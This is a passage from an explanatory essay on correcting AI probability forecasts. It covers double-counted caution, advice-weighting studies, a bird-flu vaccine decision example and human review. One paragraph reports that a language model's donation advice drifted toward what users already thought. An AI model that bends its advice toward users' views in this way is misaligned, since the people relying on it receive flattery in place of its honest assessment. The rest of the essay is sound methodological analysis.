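Forecasts that are calibrated for the options being compared avoid the optimizer's curse without any shrinking. If candidates given 61% succeed 61% of the time, whatever the other nine forecasts are, then a 61% forecast isn't too high just because it was the highest of the ten. But a forecaster can be calibrated across all kinds of drugs, whose chances differ widely, and still exaggerate the differences among ten similar ones. The curse also arises if someone takes ten forecasts of one event and acts on the highest, even if each is calibrated on its own. Averaging the ten avoids this.

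### Counting caution several times

Most people don't act directly on an advisor's forecast. They combine it with their own opinion, which is another kind of shrinking. If the advisor has already shrunk the forecast, people may correct for the same doubt a second time.

A person with no view of their own might start at 50% and give the log odds of an AI system's forecast a weight of 0.3. A forecast of 90% would then move them to 66%. If the developer had already shrunk that forecast to 75%, the person would move only to 58%.

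| Forecast the person hears | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.6 | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (raw) | 66% | 79% | 90% |
| 75% (shrunk) | 58% | 66% | 75% |

Suppose the correct probability is 75% and the threshold for taking protective action is 60%. The person who heard the shrunk forecast and gave it a weight of 0.3 won't act, although they should. If they also raise their threshold because they distrust AI, the decision will reflect the same doubt three times, through the shrinking, the low weight and the higher threshold. Someone with no information of their own should give a calibrated forecast full weight.

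The weight of 0.3 is realistic for advice from other people. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of historical events. He then showed them another student's estimate of each date and let them revise their answers, with a bonus for accuracy. On average they moved 27% of the way to the other estimate, and 28 of the 30 gave it less weight than their own. Taking the advice made them more accurate, but they would have gained more by using it better.

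Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had found the same discounting and had also found that advisors could lose a good reputation more easily than they could gain one. To move the person with a weight of 0.3 to 75%, an advisor would have to exaggerate and say 97.5%. Listeners who notice that events given 97.5% happen only three-quarters of the time will discount the next forecast even more.

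People seem to give AI advice more weight, at least in some settings. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated a weight of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79) on advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) on advice from a personal one, so the estimates are rough. A different measure, based on how far each person's forecast moved, gave 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

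The weight people give to AI advice also varies from person to person. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged the probability that people in 160 photographs were over 21, with recommendations from an AI system. Those who were more confident in their own first judgment gave the AI less weight, and those who believed the AI was more accurate gave it more. So a developer can't cancel out the discounting in advance with one adjustment for everyone.

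Sometimes an AI's advice has already moved toward the user's own view. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who discussed a charity donation with a language model, with another person, or with nobody. Participants preferred the model's advice, but the three groups gave similar amounts. When asked directly how to split £97, the model gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its recommendations came closer to what users already thought. This evidence is only suggestive, because a donation depends more on values than on a forecast. If the same thing happens with probabilities, users are discounting a forecast that already partly reflects their own opinion.

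### A good assistant and an overconfident one

If people discount advice sensibly, an overconfident AI system might do little harm even without a correction. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they gave 991 people six questions about the end of that year, such as the level of a stock index and the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 prompted to forecast like a superforecaster, starting from base rates. A second group had the same model prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a much weaker model that was told not to forecast.

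Both assistants reduced the average error. Measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors, it was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

This result is surprising because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. Asked directly for the number of migrants, it gave a figure 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. But on that question, people with the overconfident assistant did about as well as the control group, so they can't just have copied its number. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a forecast with a strong model may help people think, whatever number it gives.

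Much of the tie came from one question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which many participants seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price. The overconfident assistant's very high numbers happened to help on that question. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference (p = 0.024). The researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than the planned analysis. But their explanation for the odd result is convincing, and the good assistant was probably better.

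The experiment is only limited evidence that uncorrected probabilities are safe to use. Its questions were about quantities, and a figure several times too high often looks wrong. Yaniv found that people give less weight to advice that is far from their own opinion, which protects them from such errors. A forecast of 90% that should have been 75% doesn't look wrong, and a listener can detect the error only from a record of past forecasts.

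### What an advisor should report

An advisor can avoid most of this double counting by reporting the raw forecast, the correction, and the reason for it separately. For example, a system could report that its ten runs averaged 90%, that events it forecast at 90% have happened 75% of the time on past questions of the same kind, and that its best estimate is therefore 75%. It should add that this estimate includes no safety margin. The user then compares 75% with their own threshold.

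The report should give the reason for the correction so that the listener knows which doubts it already covers. If the developer shrank the forecast because the system had been overconfident, the listener shouldn't discount it again for overconfidence, but may still adjust it for other reasons, such as information the system didn't have. The report should also include the anchor, the slope, and the model and questions used to fit the correction, since a correction fitted to one model may not suit the next. Developers also need to keep the raw forecasts. If they store only corrected ones, they may later fit a second correction on top of the first without realizing it.

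If a report gives both the original and the corrected probability, some people will choose whichever one suits them, and others will settle somewhere between. In the *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* experiment, participants who saw recommendations from two AI systems put a weight of 0.37 on one, 0.28 on the other, and 0.35 on their own first forecast. Someone who sees 90% and 75% might similarly treat them as two opinions, although the second is a correction of the first. So the report should state which number to use for the decision.

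An advisor that issues only warnings, without probabilities, has to choose one threshold for everyone. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* works out the expected cost when only some people heed a warning. If the share who do stays the same regardless of the threshold, the best threshold is still C/L. It may be higher if false alarms make people stop listening. Suppose C/L is 10% and the advisor's forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread from 0% to 100%. By the paper's formula, raising the threshold from 10% to 30% loses about 5% of the benefit of warnings, so it is worthwhile if it raises the share of people who heed them from 60% to 64%. Raising the threshold changes the rule for warning people, and the advisor has no reason to change the probability.

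## AI advisors on rare and severe risks

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system how likely it is that a new strain of bird flu will start spreading between people in its country within a year. The base rate is 0.1%. The system has found reports of unusual infections on poultry farms, and it forecasts 3%. An emergency vaccine order would cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion in losses if the strain spread, so the decision threshold is 2%. The raw forecast is higher, which justifies the order.

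The table shows how different corrections change that forecast. The third column compares the corrected odds with the odds at the base rate, which shows how much weight each correction still gives to the system's evidence.

| Correction | Corrected forecast | Odds compared with the base rate | Order the vaccine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 31 times | Yes |
| Slope √3 away from 50% | 0.24% | 2.4 times | No |
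| Halfway to the base rate (in log odds) | 0.55% | 5.6 times | No |
| Slope √3 away from the base rate | 28% | 380 times | Yes |
| InfoDelphi's shrinking rule | 8.4% | 92 times | Yes |

The choice of correction determines the action. The same could be true for a government that asks an AI system how likely a war, a grid failure or an AI accident is.

Alur and colleagues extremize forecasts away from 50% because they think models are too cautious. Here their slope removes more than nine-tenths of the warning, a bigger cut than moving halfway to the base rate. InfoDelphi's rule was tuned on questions that resolved Yes about a quarter of the time. It raises even a 0% forecast to 6%, so a ministry that used it would order protection against every risk it asked about.

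The 28% can be right, even though it looks absurd, if the forecasts rest on separate evidence. Suppose two surveillance teams both start from 0.1%, look at separate evidence, and each arrive at 3%. Each team's evidence multiplies the odds by about 31, so together they multiply the odds by about 955, which gives 49%. If both teams relied on the same laboratory report, the combined forecast should still be 3%. Ten runs of one model that read the same news are much closer to the second case.

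The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. If the true chance is 0.55%, ordering the vaccine wastes $14.5 million on average. If it is 28%, not ordering costs about $256 million on average. A ministry that can't tell whether 0.24% or 28% is right should take an average weighted by how plausible each is. That average passes 2% once the 28% gets a weight of about 6.5%. But the ministry needs a reason for that weight, because otherwise anyone could justify any precaution by imagining a high enough probability and giving it a small weight.

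### Why no track record settles it

A developer can't use past outcomes to fit a correction to an AI's forecasts of an event that has almost never happened. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a probability of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, that is about 5%. So even 3,000 comparable cases without an event only let the developer conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,000. It could still be one in 2,000 or one in a million.

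A pandemic reaches most countries at about the same time, so for that risk a record of 200 countries over 15 years contains something closer to 15 independent cases than to the 3,000 that come from counting every country separately.

Checking the 3% itself is also hard, because forecasts that high are rare. About 100 of them without an event would be evidence that 3% is too high, since such a run has only a 5% chance if events given 3% really happen 3% of the time. But a calibrated system's forecasts average out to the base rate, so when the base rate is 0.1%, at most one case in 30 can get a forecast of 3%. Collecting 100 therefore takes at least 3,000 cases, and developers replace their models long before that.

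The developer can use the same arithmetic to check the system without outcome data, by asking it the ministry's question for 200 countries and averaging the answers. If the average is 1%, either this year is ten times as dangerous as usual or the system overestimates the risk about tenfold. This check would catch a system that gives every country 3%, but it wouldn't show whether the system gave higher probabilities to the right countries.

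### Questions that could stand in

A developer without a record of rare events has to estimate the slope from other questions that have resolved, and ordinary benchmark questions are the most plentiful. Using them assumes that a model distorts a 3% chance in the same way as a 30% or 70% chance, but the gains that Alur and colleagues measured came mostly from forecasts near the middle of the probability scale.

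Even if that assumption holds, the slope estimate has to be very precise. With an anchor of 50%, any slope above 1.12 lowers the 3% forecast below the ministry's threshold. A slope fitted to 500 past questions has a standard error of about 0.10, so a developer who estimates a slope of 1.1 can't tell whether the corrected forecast should be 3% or 1.5%.

Questions on the same subject are a closer match. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a platform where people competed for prizes by forecasting outbreaks. After making a first forecast, each participant could see the crowd's combined forecast and discuss the question with others. Their later forecasts therefore share information, which lowers the right slope, so a slope fitted to them wouldn't suit an AI system that works alone.

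For wars and weapons, *Long range subjective probability* (2016) recommends questions about variables that rarely change, such as national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. These questions can be hard enough to test skill without being impossible to forecast, but some are too easy. It was obvious that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely than Ireland or Iceland to build nuclear weapons, so a good score on such comparisons would be little evidence of skill.

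Prediction markets have far larger records, but their errors depend on the subject and the time left. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 292 million trades on 327,000 contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the time left until the outcome, the subject, the combination of the two, and the size of the trade together explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration. A calibration slope from one subject and time horizon is therefore a poor guide to the slope for another.

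In October 2026, *PNAS* published a broader study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, whose preprint is titled *The knowability of the future*. They checked about a million forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in twelve subject areas and with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, even early on, when little information was available.

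The exceptions were in the areas that matter here. According to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. The researchers advise people to allow for these biases when they use the forecasts. This is a reason to lower a market's forecast of a war, and an AI system that copies market prices would need the same correction. It is much weaker evidence about an AI system that makes its own forecasts from the news.

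Prediction markets can overestimate rare events because correcting the price ties up traders' money for little return. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a war starts within a year costs 3 cents, and the true chance is 0.1%. A trader who knows this can buy the opposite contract for 97 cents and expect a return of about 3% after a year. That is hardly better than a savings account, so unless the platform pays interest on the stake, few people will bother to push the price down. An AI forecaster has no money tied up, so it lacks this reason to overestimate.

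Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, writes of the match between probabilities and outcomes, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, answers that calibration alone is a poor standard. This objection is even stronger for rare risks, because an advisor that gave the ministry 0.1% every year would be calibrated but would never warn anyone.

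### The chance that the reasoning is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, approach very low probabilities from another direction. A calculation that puts a risk at one in a billion is only as good as the theory, the model and the arithmetic behind it. The chance that one of these contains a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion. They discuss the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Their formula splits the probability in two:

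P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(flawed) × P(event if flawed)

Suppose an AI system forecasts 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 2% if so. The probability is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%, which is twice the forecast. Here is what the same two assumptions do to other forecasts:

| Stated forecast | After allowing for flawed reasoning |
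|---|---|
| 3% | 2.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.195% |
| 0.001% | 0.101% |
| One in a billion | 0.100% |

The adjustment barely changes the 3% forecast but greatly changes the very small ones. When the stated probability is below about 0.01%, the result depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one.

Serious mistakes of this kind happen. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. It did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as predicted.

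Averaging many runs of an AI system won't remove such a mistake if all the runs make it.

The formula shrinks the forecast toward the risk that would remain if the reasoning were worthless, and it shrinks it further the more likely that is. It can therefore be used to check the other corrections. If the ministry would fall back on the 0.1% base rate whenever the system's reasoning was worthless, the 3% forecast drops below the 2% threshold only when the chance of that is above 34%. Moving the forecast halfway to the base rate in log-odds, to 0.55%, is equivalent to assuming an 84% chance that the reasoning is worthless. Extremizing it to 0.24% is equivalent to assuming a 95% chance. Anyone who applies either correction should be willing to defend the probability it implies.

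Critics can object that the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are both guesses. Nobody knows that the first is 5% rather than 1%, or that the second is 2% rather than 0.1%, and the estimate of the flaw rate could itself be flawed. If the risk in the flawed case is only 0.1%, the adjustment leaves a forecast of 0.1% unchanged. This uncertainty weakens any particular result, but it doesn't justify accepting a stated risk of one in a billion, because nobody could defend a flaw rate that low either.

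The adjustment can also count the same doubt twice, for example if the AI advisor has already raised its forecast from 0.05% to 0.1% "in case I'm missing something". To avoid this, the advisor should report the probability that follows if its argument is sound, and the ministry can then adjust for the chance that the argument is flawed.

A more serious problem is that the formula could raise every risk to the same level. Suppose someone lists 1,000 unrelated disasters, each with a very low stated probability, and assigns each a 5% chance that the reasoning behind its forecast is flawed and a 2% annual risk if it is. Each disaster then has a risk of about 0.1% a year, so one on the list should happen every year on average. If none has happened in decades, the assumptions are too high for most of the entries. The risk in the flawed case therefore has to come from what is known about each danger.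 The argument is a convincing warning against extremely low forecasts, but it is a weak rule for setting them.

### Limits on extreme forecasts

Some developers of forecasting bots deal with the same problem by setting limits on their bots' forecasts. In Metaculus's fall 2025 survey, these limits were associated with higher scores. Of the 29 prize winners who answered, 11 had set limits, including seven of the top 15 and four of the other 14. A difference of three developers is weak evidence for a general rule.

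The scoring explains the appeal of shrinking. Suppose one bot forecasts 0.1% and another forecasts 3%. On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, the first bot gains about 3 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 340 if it does, so it needs about 115 gains to make up for one loss.

Bots' forecasts near 0% or 100% are wrong more often than their reasoning suggests, because bots misread questions, rely on old news, or assume that an open question has already resolved. One developer reported losing 80 points on one question because of a mistake about units. Suppose a bot misunderstands one question in 50, and half of those resolve against its forecast. Its forecasts of 0.1% should then be about 1.1%, even if its reasoning is perfect whenever it understands the question. A limit of 1% is a crude version of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's adjustment, because it assumes that every question has the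 same chance of a flaw.

A limit on forecasts that works in a tournament would make an advisor on rare risks useless. With a 5% floor, like the one Aitchison and colleagues used, every rare risk would be above the ministry's 2% threshold. The ministry would do better to look for the misread questions, which a person can often spot in a minute. A limit leaves them in place and distorts all the other forecasts as well.

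### How bad it could get

A ministry also needs to know how large an outbreak could become. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can be worse at estimating this.

Researchers asked 28 models to forecast quantities in games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which simulated empires grow, fight and sometimes collapse. Each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th (a value it thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below) to the 90th. The researchers scored the whole range and compared the scores with each model's general capability. More capable models did better on the shortest-term forecasts (rank correlation 0.67) but worse on the longest-term ones (−0.42).

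Most of the loss in accuracy came from the 90th percentile estimates. When growth had been accelerating, the more capable models forecast that the acceleration would continue and raised these estimates, which were far too high when growth stopped. Their 10th percentile estimates hardly changed.

To isolate the cause, the researchers made up epidemics that grow exponentially until a public health measure stops them. More capable models did worse on these (−0.62) but better when growth was linear and then crashed (0.61). The problem therefore seems to require both accelerating growth and a chance that the growth stops.

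The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation and measles. The measles data are the most convincing, because the researchers used every suitable season from 1928 to 1962 instead of choosing ones that ended in a crash. More capable models forecast measles cases better two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). Influenza did not show the pattern because its growth is less explosive, so it is unclear whether a new bird flu would.

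Models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 tests when asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, but knowing the history didn't reliably improve their forecasts. When forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions don't reveal this failure. In the Freeciv tests, more capable models did better on the Brier score (0.45). Suppose the question is whether an outbreak will pass 5,000 cases, and it reaches 10,000. Two models could get the same Brier score even if one had a 90th percentile of 20,000 and the other 100,000. So a slope fitted on ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions gives no evidence about how far to trust a worst-case estimate.

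Whether the higher estimate is a mistake depends on how often the worst case happens. The usual penalty for a 90th-percentile estimate is a tenth of the gap when the outcome is below the estimate and nine-tenths when it is above. If the outbreak reaches 10,000 cases, raising the estimate from 20,000 to 100,000 raises the penalty from 1,000 to 9,000. If it reaches 100,000, the higher estimate lowers the penalty from 72,000 to zero. Raising the estimate therefore lowers the average penalty if more than 10% of such outbreaks become that large. In the measles data, the higher estimates tracked the severe peaks better but scored worse in the many ordinary seasons. A ministry preparing for a severe season might accept that trade, but a hospital ordering beds for an average winter would not.

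Forecasts of AI progress have erred in the other direction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. AI had done so by November. Extremizing that forecast with a slope of √3 would have lowered it to 0.6%. Accelerating growth stopped in the epidemics but has continued in AI, so a correction learned from one would make forecasts about the other worse. This problem also affects AI systems' estimates of the risk of an AI accident, because that risk depends on how capable the systems will be.

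### If nobody acts

The decision threshold applies to the chance of the event if the ministry does nothing. An AI system asked whether the outbreak will happen may factor in the ministry's likely response. Suppose the risk is 2.5% without the vaccine, ordering the vaccine would cut it by three-quarters, and the system thinks there is an 80% chance that the ministry will order it. Its forecast is then 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 0.625%, or 1%. The ministry compares 1% with its 2% threshold and does nothing, so the true risk is 2.5%. No slope fixes this, because the system correctly forecast the risk given the ministry's likely response, and the ministry needed the risk without the vaccine.

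The ministry should instead ask how likely the outbreak is if it doesn't order the vaccine. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions like this about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, seemingly because they didn't fully understand what the questions meant. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. Until its results are out, the good scores of late 2026 are evidence only about ordinary questions.

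Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments order vaccines when they are already worried, so in past data outbreaks may be more common after an order than without one. The ministry wants to know what the order would change. Alexander suggests that an AI system could approximate the order's effect by forecasting every combination of the other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works. The institute is testing such questions in Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

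Acting on a warning also makes its accuracy harder to judge. If the ministry orders the vaccine and no outbreak follows, the 3% forecast looks like a false alarm whether or not the order prevented an outbreak. A developer who then fits a correction to the outcomes will shrink the probabilities even for warnings that helped prevent outbreaks.

### Longer horizons

Many severe risks play out over decades, and the evidence on how accurate forecasts are over such long periods is poor. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving commissioned a follow-up to a large study of past predictions, focused on long-range ones, and found the follow-up's results hard to learn from. A ten-year forecast made today will resolve long after the model that made it is obsolete.

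Another problem with extremizing away from 50% is that the result depends heavily on whether someone happened to ask about a year or a decade. A risk of 3% a year amounts to about 26% over ten years, if the years are independent. Extremizing the yearly forecast first gives 0.24% a year, or 2.4% over the decade. Extremizing the ten-year forecast directly gives 14%.

Anchoring on the base rate mostly avoids this, because the base rate also grows with the period, from 0.1% for one year to about 1% for ten. Moving the yearly forecast halfway to its base rate gives 5.4% over the decade, and doing the same to the ten-year forecast gives 5.6%. This is a good reason to prefer the base rate as the anchor, whatever the slope, for risks that people describe over many different periods.

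### What human oversight can add

Alur and colleagues call for human oversight of AI forecasting. People have no better track record than AI on rare risks, so a reviewer who replaces the 3% with a number that feels right adds little. Reviewers can help more by checking the reasoning, including whether the farm infections are real, whether several reports trace back to one laboratory, and whether the evidence is really 31 times more likely if an outbreak is coming than if one isn't.

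Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula gives an estimate of the effect of such a review. If a reviewer catches half of all flawed arguments and never rejects a sound one, an argument that passes has about a 2.6% chance of being flawed, down from 5%, and the adjusted risk falls from 0.195% to about 0.15%.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that forecasting is often valuable for the process as well as the number, because a scenario exercise makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together. A minister who has taken part in one knows what the vaccine order is for and which news should change the plan, while a minister who was only given a 3% probability of an outbreak would have to work this out after it began.
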